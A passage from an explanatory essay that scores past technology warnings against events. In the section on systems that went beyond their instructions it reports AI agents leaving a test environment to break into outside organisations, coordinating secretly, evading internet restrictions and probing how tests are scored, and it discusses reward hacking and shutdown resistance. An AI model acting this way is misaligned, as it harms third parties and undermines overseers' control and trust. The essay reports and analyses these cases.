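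Then a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan, a Chinese city with a leading laboratory for the study of such viruses. By the end of 2020 it had killed well over a million people, most of them in the second half of the year. That met the number and date in Rees's forecast, whether "casualties" means only the dead or also the sick. Rees wins the bet if the virus escaped from a laboratory, and Pinker wins if it spread from animals to people through the wildlife trade.

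About 18 months into the pandemic, UnHerd noted that the betting period had ended but nobody had settled the bet. In its heading, the *New Statesman* article *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021) asked whether it was time to decide a winner. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, predicted that Rees would probably have to pay and that this would be the wrong result.

The evidence has not settled the disagreement over the virus's origin. Many of the earliest known cases clustered around a market that sold live animals, which supports an animal origin. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and China has not released all the data that investigators requested. In January 2025 the CIA said it favoured a laboratory origin, with low confidence. In June a World Health Organization expert group said that most of the available evidence supported an animal origin,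 but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak. Cobb calls it a mistake to blame gain-of-function research.

Unlike Joy's, Rees's forecast had a firm deadline and a threshold that anyone could check against death counts. But it did not specify how to establish the cause. Investigators may need a laboratory's records to do that, and a laboratory or government that was responsible would have good reason to hide them. Naming a judge in advance would have produced a winner, but perhaps not a reliable answer, since the CIA and the World Health Organization leaned in opposite directions. The word "bioerror" is also imprecise. The terms do not make clear whether it would cover a researcher catching the virus from a bat while collecting samples in a cave.

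The two men could have agreed that Pinker would win unless someone proved a human cause by a certain date. That rule would have been easy to apply, but it would have favoured Pinker if evidence was lost. Or they could have split the money according to a panel's estimate, so that a 30 per cent probability of a laboratory origin gave Rees's charity $120 of the $400. That would have reflected the uncertainty, but the fairness of the split would have depended on the quality of the panel's estimate.

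A win for Rees would not confirm Joy's White Plague scenario, because the bet covers an accidental leak of a natural virus, which requires neither genetic engineering nor a murderer. A win would show that Rees was right about the danger of biological research, but not that he was right about the lone attackers who also worried him.

### Can AI teach a novice?

Rees and Joy both assumed that the necessary skills would spread. AI chatbots might spread them faster, because they can answer a beginner's questions at any hour, and the newest models beat experts on some written biology tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help novices do laboratory work.

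Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI, while the other could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on harmless tasks that imitate the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

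| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The groups differed by only one person in the core tasks, which is almost no evidence about which group did better. Hong and colleagues' 95 per cent confidence interval puts the success rate with AI between about a quarter of the rate without it and 2.6 times that rate. They had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

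Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group finished the cell-culture task about six days sooner on average, and a larger share of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report.

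The participants' experience shows why the gain was small. The models often gave wrong answers in the DNA assembly task, and beginners could not always tell. People who used AI more did no better at cell culture than those who used it less. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because handling living cells is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading.

The internet group's result may be the most useful for judging Joy's warning. Most of its members could not complete the core tasks, even though the researchers gave them a working laboratory, paid them and let them try as often as they liked. They also did not have to obtain materials or connect the steps into one project, as a real attacker would. Knowledge alone was not enough for most novices in eight weeks. But a few did succeed, and an attacker might have more time, training or help.

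Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate. The AI models they tested date from mid-2025, well over a year ago, and people are getting better at using AI. The trial also tested only beginners, and a trained biologist who could recognise a model's mistakes might gain much more from its help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the large AI companies, helped to fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

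### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet. Many biological molecules can come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars.

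Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium in time. The viruses and microbes that keep bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. The scientists feared that it could spread through ecosystems and cause fatal infections in many plants and animals, including humans. Of the risks biologists now take seriously, this one most resembles grey goo, though ordinary bacteria show that such an organism is at least physically plausible. A mirror bacterium would have trouble finding food, since many nutrients would have the wrong handedness, but the scientists thought it could live on nutrients that have no handedness.

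They estimated that building a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade and a very large effort. Unlike the dangers Joy described, therefore, this one could not be created by a lone attacker, at least at first. They recommended that nobody try to build one, and that funders not support the work, unless compelling evidence showed it to be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

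The scientists of 1975 could test their fears in small steps, starting with weakened bacteria and relaxing the rules as they learned more. This is harder with mirror life because the first living mirror cell could itself be dangerous. Researchers can still learn something without creating one, for example by exposing immune cells to individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. But if everyone follows the recommendation not to create mirror life, we may never find out whether the warning was right.

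Mirror life was one of the main subjects of the anniversary meeting at Asilomar, and the meeting's entreaties included a call to reject the idea that mirror organisms are inevitable. Scientists held further meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. The same year, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but its recommendation does not bind any government. Governments have mostly sought advice rather than passed laws.

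The scientists who issued the warning did not want to stop research on mirror molecules, which might make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The difficult decision is where research should stop between a mirror molecule and a mirror cell. A mirror ribosome, which could build mirror proteins, would let companies make such drugs more cheaply but would also be a step toward a living mirror cell.

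## AI warnings against what deployed systems did

Warnings about AI text generators can be compared with events, unlike the warning about mirror bacteria, which nobody has built yet. AI companies have been releasing text generators since 2019, and people have used them for work, politics and crime. If the warnings were right, the harms should by now show up in spam, election results, payrolls and incident reports.

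### GPT-2 and the misuse of text generators

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that writes text by predicting one word after another. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would hold back the full model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It feared that people would use such systems to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, mass-produce abusive or fake social media posts, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was a co-author.

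OpenAI said it was not sure that withholding the full GPT-2 model was right, and it acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped mainly to give people more time to discuss the dangers. It published a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported that most academic specialists in language processing reacted badly, complaining that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention.

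When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could train the model further to write propaganda for white supremacy, jihadism and other causes. OpenAI had not seen anyone do this, but said it could not know of every threat.

The delay doesn't explain this quiet outcome well, because no flood of fake articles followed the full release either. GPT-2 wasn't good enough to produce one. According to OpenAI, it needed a few tries to produce a good passage, produced a reasonable one about half the time on familiar subjects, and sometimes described fires burning under water.

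The misuse came with better models. *Generative propaganda*, a study of a propaganda site with ties to Russia, reports that the site produced more disinformation after it began to use AI, and that readers in a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. Spammers used a later OpenAI model to write a different message for each website they targeted, and reached about 80,000 sites. OODA Loop reports that nobody noticed the spammers' activity for four months, and that OpenAI closed their account after a security firm reported them.

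OpenAI only partly anticipated how people would misuse its model. It first built defences against dangers such as misleading political content. It later wrote that the real cases included spam for dubious medical products and people acting out racist fantasies, both of which had been less prominent in its early risk assessments.

Covert political campaigns did use AI, but few people saw the results. The Decoder reported that none of the influence networks in one OpenAI study got past the second level of a six-level impact scale. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI concluded that AI-written content did not decide how much attention such posts received, and that the popularity of the accounts posting them probably mattered more. The campaigns have continued, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described another group of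 accounts that the company had banned.

These reports have an obvious weakness, since OpenAI can see only what people do with its own models and has an interest in reporting that the damage was small. Still, it is fairly clear that the warning was a false alarm about GPT-2 itself but correctly described how people would misuse text generators. It gave no date, and the damage so far looks more like a nuisance than a crisis.

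### Deepfakes and elections

In January 2024, with elections due that year in dozens of countries, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation "the most severe short-term risk the world faces" and warned that AI was amplifying false information that could destabilise societies. In August, the computer scientist Hany Farid said in *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* (Farid and McIsaac, 2024) that such misinformation "will definitely impact the 2024 election", but that nobody knew how much. Farid's prediction is almost impossible to refute, because a single changed vote would make it true.

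In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University compared such fears with the 78 uses of AI that Wired magazine had recorded in elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a copy of his own voice to read out messages he had typed, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid retribution from the government.

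In each of the other 39 cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that hiring actors, video editors or Photoshop experts to create the same deception without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. A human impersonator could have recorded the imitation of Joe Biden's voice that told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite a News Literacy Project count in which "cheap fakes", made with simple editing or misleading captions, were seven times as common as AI content in misinformation about the American election.

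Kapoor and Narayanan think the supply of false stories matters less than the demand for them. People accept even crude stories that fit what they already believe, and reject stories that don't, so making false stories easier to produce changes few minds.

This study is good evidence against the most dramatic forecasts, but it has limits. Wired's list contains only cases that somebody noticed, and a similar list by the German Marshall Fund has 133 entries. The cost of a single item is also a poor guide to the cost of a campaign that needs thousands of different items, which is where AI saves the most money. Kapoor and Narayanan were also assessing their own forecast, since they had predicted before the study that AI would not cause a wave of misinformation.

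Brookings objected that the data were too thin to support either the warnings or the claim that AI did not matter. A poll taken about a month and a half before the vote found that most Americans were highly concerned about misleading AI content, which shows how widely the alarm had spread but not how much harm the content did. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* drew on a wider review of research to argue that people had overestimated AI's influence on election outcomes.

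*Generative Propaganda* (2025), which examined Taiwan and India, also reports fewer deceptive deepfakes than journalists and fact-checkers had expected, but explains this differently. According to the paper, political consultants and influencers made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote a candidate, because deception could bring lawsuits and damage their reputations. If that is right, deceptive deepfakes could become more common when people no longer fear those consequences, even if voters remain as hard to persuade as Kapoor and Narayanan believe.

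In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit in the week of the vote, rather than relying on cases that journalists had noticed. They used a trained detector to look for AI-generated images, and it flagged 5.9 per cent of the images. About half of these were harmless jokes and illustrations or had nothing to do with politics. On X, where the rate was highest at 7.9 per cent, deepfakes received 0.5 per cent of all views, and politically harmful ones 0.1 per cent.

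In a test on similar images, the detector missed 22 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.8 per cent of the real pictures. If those error rates held for the whole collection, the true share of deepfakes was about 6.6 per cent, and roughly one flagged image in eight was real. These errors would not overturn the finding that few people saw the harmful deepfakes. Livernoche and colleagues were more worried about a small group of realistic fake news pictures, which drew more views than most other political deepfakes.

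Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, gathered text and images from the websites, X accounts and emails of 12,977 American candidates between 2023 and 2025. The amount of AI content rose significantly, and campaigns often did not disclose it. Candidates in states with laws against deceptive AI content used modestly less AI in federal races, but no less in state and city races.

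The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted 33 political advertisements made or altered with AI by May 2026 and 164 by early September. Of the 164, 69 per cent carried no notice that AI had been used. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* the midterm elections, the count was close to 300 by the last weekend before the vote. Campaigns had spent more than $187 million promoting them, compared with about $50,000 in 2024. Some of that increase may reflect closer tracking, but one this large must be mostly real.

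Several of the advertisements were what people had feared in 2024. The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) described one in which the Texan Democrat James Talarico appears to recite his old social media posts in front of a Texas flag, with a small "AI generated" label in a corner. Strategists and experts said before the election that such advertisements seemed to be working. A later one showed Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon, and another showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat in Michigan, laughing at cards that celebrated the attacks of 11 September 2001, but both men won.

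Their victories don't prove that the advertisements had no effect, because Democrats won easily across the country and an advertisement could have taken two points from a candidate who still won. But the 2024 warning was about destabilised societies and stolen elections, and by that standard it was a false alarm in both 2024 and 2026. The people who predicted that campaigns would fill up with realistic fakes were right, but it happened about two years later than they expected.

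Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that the bigger danger is a slow loss of trust, because people who know about deepfakes can dismiss real evidence as fake. Researchers could test this separate warning only with surveys repeated over many years, not with election results.

### Three forecasts about jobs

Forecasts about work should be easier to check, because governments and payroll companies count jobs every month. The table lists three of the best-known forecasts.

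| Forecast | Claim | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, 2013 | "about 47 percent of total US employment is at risk" | "perhaps a decade or two", so 2023 to 2033 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | "People should stop training radiologists now" | AI better than radiologists in five years, or possibly ten |
| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent | One to five years, so 2026 to 2030 |

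Frey and Osborne, both at Oxford, began *The Future of Employment* (2013) by asking AI researchers which of 70 occupations computers could take over. They then trained a statistical model on those answers and on nine characteristics of each occupation, such as how much originality or persuasion it requires. They used the model to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. Forty-seven per cent of American workers were in occupations with a probability above 70 per cent.

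The figure describes what machines might be able to do. Frey and Osborne said they had not tried to estimate how many jobs would disappear. Many readers took the figure as a forecast of mass unemployment, and that forecast has failed so far. American employers had about 20 million more workers on their payrolls in 2025 than in 2013.

A fairer test is whether the jobs at risk did worse than other jobs. Georgieff and Milanez (2021), in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, used a later measure of risk that builds on Frey and Osborne's approach and compared occupations across 21 countries between 2012 and 2019. Employment grew by 6 per cent in the high-risk occupations and by 18 per cent in the low-risk ones. The ranking was therefore informative, but the high-risk jobs grew more slowly instead of disappearing. Frey and Osborne's last deadline is 2033, and they wrote before language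 models, which can now do work that their method treated as fairly safe.

Hinton made a more specific forecast at a conference in Toronto in November 2016. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet. Those ten years have now passed, and American hospitals are short of radiologists. In 2025, radiology training programmes offered a record of about 1,200 places.

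Hinton has since said that he was speaking only about reading images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. A Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women gives him some support on images, because doctors who used AI to screen for breast cancer found more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings. But doctors still did the remaining readings, and radiologists also choose scans, perform procedures and talk to colleagues and patients. Faster reading can also create more work if hospitals respond by ordering more scans.

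His advice was about training people, so it was still wrong under the narrower meaning. If medical schools had followed it, the shortage would now be far worse. Among the AI warnings, this is the clearest example of the harm an inaccurate one could have done. It came from a scientist who understood the technology as well as anyone but knew much less about radiologists' daily work.

Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030, so it is too early to judge. American unemployment was a little over 4 per cent at the start of 2026, less than half the lowest figure he gave. The best evidence for his forecast concerns young workers. In August 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", which used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed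 to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations had not seen a similar decline.

The August 2026 update put the gap at 19 per cent. Its title begins "No Widespread Displacement", which is a fair summary of the rest of the labour market. The 19 per cent is relative to employment of young people in less exposed jobs. If that had grown by 5 per cent, their employment in the exposed jobs would have fallen by about 15 per cent. Some of the missing workers may have found jobs in other occupations.

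Other economists doubt that AI caused the gap. Interest rates rose sharply from March 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank et al., 2026) used American unemployment insurance records and found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours.

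These findings weaken the case that AI caused the decline, but don't refute it. A decline that began before ChatGPT must have had another cause at first, but AI could have prolonged it. The Danish study mainly compared people who already had jobs, while the American one concerns the young people whom companies may have stopped hiring. The Stanford team also found that the gap remained when they compared workers within the same companies, which should remove the effect of an employer having a bad year. The gap later grew, after interest rates began to fall. AI is probably responsible for some of the 19 per cent, but nobody has shown how much.

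Even if AI caused the whole gap, the loss would be well under half of all entry-level office jobs, because the gap covers only the most exposed occupations. Amodei's forecast requires a much faster decline over the next three and a half years. Like Joy, he said "could", but a fair scorer should still judge his forecast by the numbers he chose.

### Systems that went beyond their instructions

The fear of losing control of machines is older than any of these products. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that people who hand a task to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made a more specific prediction. He wrote that unless its designers took special precautions, a robot whose only goal was to win at chess would resist being switched off, "try to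 break into other machines and make copies of itself", and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

Omohundro's robot does these things without malice, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more computers and harder to reach if the robot is switched off. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and several colleagues gave a more modest warning, that a system might score well without doing its job. For example, a cleaning robot might cover its own cameras so that it sees no mess. Researchers call this reward hacking.

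For years the evidence came from video games and laboratory tests, but in 2026 it began to come from incidents on other people's computers. OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, could attack computer systems. Between 11 and 13 July, agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which was not part of the test. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

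METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined the agents' records in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant about 1,200 agents to work separately, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR judged that their main aim was to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

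On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations, the earliest in April, during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. In September OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI also dropped plans for an October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests.

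The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured how often such behaviour occurs by putting an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network with some of the model's safeguards switched off. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test put nobody at risk, and the public version of Astra has the safeguards switched on. The result fits Omohundro's argument, which implies that the danger should grow with ability, but two models in one kind of test are a very small sample.

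| Part of the prediction | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Systems pursue a goal past the limits people set | Supported by several incidents at two companies |
| They enter outside systems without permission | Supported |
| They seek to score well instead of doing the task | Supported, if METR read the agents' motives correctly |
| They successfully resist being switched off | Not shown; the companies stopped the agents and the training run |
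| They gain lasting control over people or institutions | Nothing of the kind has happened |
| They cause human extinction | No evidence from these events |

The first three rows count as a success for the early theorists, who described this behaviour long before anybody could build a system capable of it. But they support a smaller claim than the last two. The July agents were trying to do well in a test, and METR did not conclude that they wanted power for its own sake. The setting also made this behaviour more likely, because OpenAI had asked the agents to attack other computers, which gave them more reason to break into something than an agent that books flights would have.

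Before a break-in could lead to extinction, a system would also have to keep its access after people noticed, obtain money or equipment, and defeat everyone who tried to stop it. Nobody has observed a system doing these things, and the July incident is no evidence that one could. The incident does weaken the argument that such behaviour is only science fiction, because the first step has happened without anybody intending it.

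### Jerry Kaplan's objection, and an audit from 2025

Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, interviewed Kaplan, an entrepreneur who earned one of the first doctorates in AI, in 1979, and now teaches at Stanford. Kaplan called the public debate a "clown show". As he described it, the fear is that systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them, and decide to wipe out humanity, which he called "complete and absolute nonsense". He compared chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite. He thought agents were different, and said people should worry about cybersecurity and about who pays when a product does damage.

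Much of this is reasonable. The events of July were a cybersecurity failure, and product liability would give OpenAI a strong reason to prevent another one. Anthropic's break-ins happened because people misconfigured the tests, an ordinary engineering mistake with a standard remedy. Companies ended all of these incidents by the usual means.

But Kaplan's description fits films better than it fits Omohundro's argument, in which the chess robot never comes alive or feels exploited. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed a goal, some ability and an inadequate barrier, but not consciousness or resentment. So even if Kaplan is right that machines will not rise up in anger, he could still be wrong about loss of control.

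People still disagree about whether ordinary engineering will keep up with new agents. Kaplan's list of worries is about right if better barriers and heavier fines can contain each new generation. But if agents become able to defeat any barrier that engineers can test in advance, cybersecurity failures could lead to something much worse. We can't tell which will happen from one year of incidents, all of which were contained.

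*Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025) made the sceptical case with more attention to evidence. It examined the argument for extinction step by step and reported that nobody had observed any of three things the argument requires: sustained recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems; "autonomous strategic awareness"; and a lethal, unfixable conflict between a system's goals and human survival. It concluded that the extinction thesis was speculation, which distracted people from the growing power of technology companies.

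A year later, AI systems have clearly begun to help build their successors, but they don't yet do it alone. Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. In an independent trial by Kirgis and colleagues in July, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the scientists who had posed the questions rejected both results.

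Strategic awareness is harder to score because the phrase is vague. Many people would call it strategy when agents study how a test is marked and organise hundreds of other agents to find out more. A sceptic could reply that the agents are carrying out a narrow task in an unexpected way. Nothing has changed on the third point, as no system has shown a lethal aim that its developers could not correct.

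*Humanity in the Age of AI* was largely accurate about 2025 but a poor guide to 2026. It inferred too much from what existing systems had not yet done, and AI systems did some of those things within eight months. OpenAI made the opposite mistake in 2019, when it expected GPT-2 to enable harms that only better models made practical.

### Did safety advocates cry wolf?

At a New York Times conference in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He said people were starting to discount their predictions because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". The advocates' record would be terrible if the same people had predicted that GPT-2, GPT-4 and their successors would each cause a catastrophe.

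The best-known AI warnings did not predict that deployed systems would cause a catastrophe by a particular date. The GPT-2 announcement warned of fake news, impersonation and spam, and did not mention extinction. The pause letter of March 2023 did not ask for GPT-4 to be withdrawn, and neither it nor the extinction statement two months later gave a date for a disaster. Hinton said in 2023 that AI might become smarter than people in five to 20 years, which means 2028 at the earliest.

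The warnings about AI that have failed most clearly came from people other than those who warn about superintelligence, or concerned other subjects. The World Economic Forum, which warned about elections, is not a pressure group against superintelligence. Hinton made his mistake about radiologists seven years before he became known for warning about extinction, and he made it out of enthusiasm for a technology he expected to do good.

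But the charge has some basis. In 2023 The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, proposed strict rules for models trained with at least 10²³ calculations. Developers would have had to withdraw any model they could not show to be "absolutely trustworthy". The research group Epoch estimates that Meta's largest Llama 2 model, released that summer, was already above the threshold. People have since used many far larger models without a catastrophe. Under those rules, developers might have had to withdraw useful products for very little gain in safety.

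People can support regulating a technology without predicting a disaster, just as they can support restaurant fire inspections without expecting every restaurant to burn down. But a strict rule implies a view about how large the danger is. If the rule would have applied to dozens of models that turned out to be harmless, it is fair to ask whether the people who proposed it overestimated the risk.

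Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning poses a different problem because he has repeatedly refused to say when he expects a catastrophe. The warning can therefore stand no matter how many new models turn out to be safe, and listeners aren't unreasonable to tire of it.

The larger the risk someone claimed, the more the safe releases count against their warning. If someone had put the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent for each new generation of models, the chance of getting through five generations safely would be about 3 per cent, so five safe releases would be strong evidence that this person was wrong. If the claim had been 5 per cent, the chance of getting through all five would be 77 per cent, and the safe releases would be weak evidence. Most of the people whom critics accuse of crying wolf never gave a figure for any particular model, so we can't say how strongly the safe releases count against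 them.

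## Reviews of many past warnings

A few warnings about AI are too small a sample to show how often warnings turn out to be right, so researchers have collected dozens of older cases, mostly about chemicals, medicines, food and media. Most researchers looked either only for warnings that people had ignored until the harm came or only for fears that now seem silly.

### Warnings that people ignored

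The European Environment Agency, an EU body, published the best-known collection of ignored warnings in two volumes. The first, in 2001, contained 14 case studies, on subjects including asbestos, mad cow disease and the industrial chemicals called PCBs. The second, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added others on subjects such as leaded petrol, mercury and tobacco smoke.

In many of the chapters, somebody notices a danger early, manufacturers defend their product, and governments act decades later. Public health scientists warned about leaded petrol in 1925, for example, but the industry kept a near monopoly on research into it until the 1970s. In the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, a chapter that draws on both volumes, David Gee found precautionary action in only five of 34 case studies. He adds that regulators moved quickly against the hormone drug DES,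 the plastics ingredient vinyl chloride and the pesticide DBCP, but only after they had seen people harmed. In each case, they acted on evidence from just four to seven patients, who had very rare cancers or, for DBCP, low sperm counts.

We can't use five out of 34 to estimate how often governments ignore warnings, because the agency's editors and advisers chose the topics. They asked experts who had already studied each subject extensively to write about it. The agency acknowledges that in most of its cases, somebody warned and nobody took preventive action. While preparing the first volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable.

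### From the CFC warning to the ban

One case in the 2001 volume is the damage to the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. The ozone layer protects people from ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculate that CFCs will release chlorine in the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone |
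| 1977 | Johnson & Johnson stops using CFCs in its aerosols |
| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most aerosols |
| 1985 | British scientists report a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica |
| 1987 | Governments agree in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production |
| 1996 | An almost complete ban on production takes effect in developed countries |

The first worldwide limits came 13 years after the warning, and the ban in developed countries came 22 years after it. The response to asbestos was much slower. A British factory inspector described the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain banned the last common type in 1999.

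Molina and Rowland warned of ozone loss before anyone had observed it. Scientists later revised their estimates of the eventual loss several times, and by 1984 these had fallen to a few per cent, so a critic could reasonably have called the warning exaggerated. Then the ozone hole appeared over Antarctica, where clouds in the cold polar air make chlorine far more destructive. The chemists were right that chlorofluorocarbons would damage the ozone layer, but no model had predicted the hole's location or size.

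The warning was also partly self-defeating, because governments stopped production and prevented most of the expected skin cancers. The ozone layer has still appeared on lists of false alarms, including one in a 1994 book by Joseph Bast and colleagues.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner checked such lists in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases in which someone had claimed that regulators acted against a risk that was not real. Two of the three researchers described the study again in the agency's 2013 volume.

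In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if it passed two tests. First, regulators must have suspected a risk and taken measures to reduce it, such as a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label. Second, later evidence must have shown with "high confidence", meaning a probability of at least 67 per cent, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. For the second test, they looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for those by national agencies, and finally for articles in scientific journals.

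| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The researchers classified nuclear power under "too narrow a definition" because critics had considered only accidents and radiation near the plants, not radioactive waste or cost. Nitrites involve a trade-off because they can form substances that cause cancer but also prevent botulism, an often fatal kind of food poisoning. American regulators required meat producers to use less nitrite but did not ban it.

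The four genuine false alarms were all American:

- **Swine flu, 1976.** A new strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and one died. It resembled the virus of 1918, so President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme, because some had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease of the nerves. The epidemic never came.
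- **Saccharin, 1977.** The government required a warning label on this sweetener after it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that it doesn't affect humans in the same way.
- **Food irradiation.** In 1968 regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon because some animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving young. Later reviews found irradiated food safe for consumers, but regulators were slow to approve it.
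- **Southern corn leaf blight, 1971.** The Department of Agriculture called for extra planting because it expected this crop disease to ruin much of the harvest, as it had the year before. The disease returned but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

The swine flu decision did the most harm to human health of the four. By mid-December 1976, officials had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, including six deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but others thought distribution would then take too long. British researchers had infected six volunteers, of whom four developed only minor symptoms. Still, Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was obviously wrong at the time, because earlier new strains had always led to major epidemics.

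Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced" and should not prevent precaution where it is warranted. They write that false alarms are few compared with ignored warnings. Their study strongly supports a narrower conclusion, that critics' lists of needless regulation are unreliable. They cite the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* for 28 of their 88 cases, but agree with it about only two, saccharin and food irradiation.

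### Who judged, and what stayed unresolved

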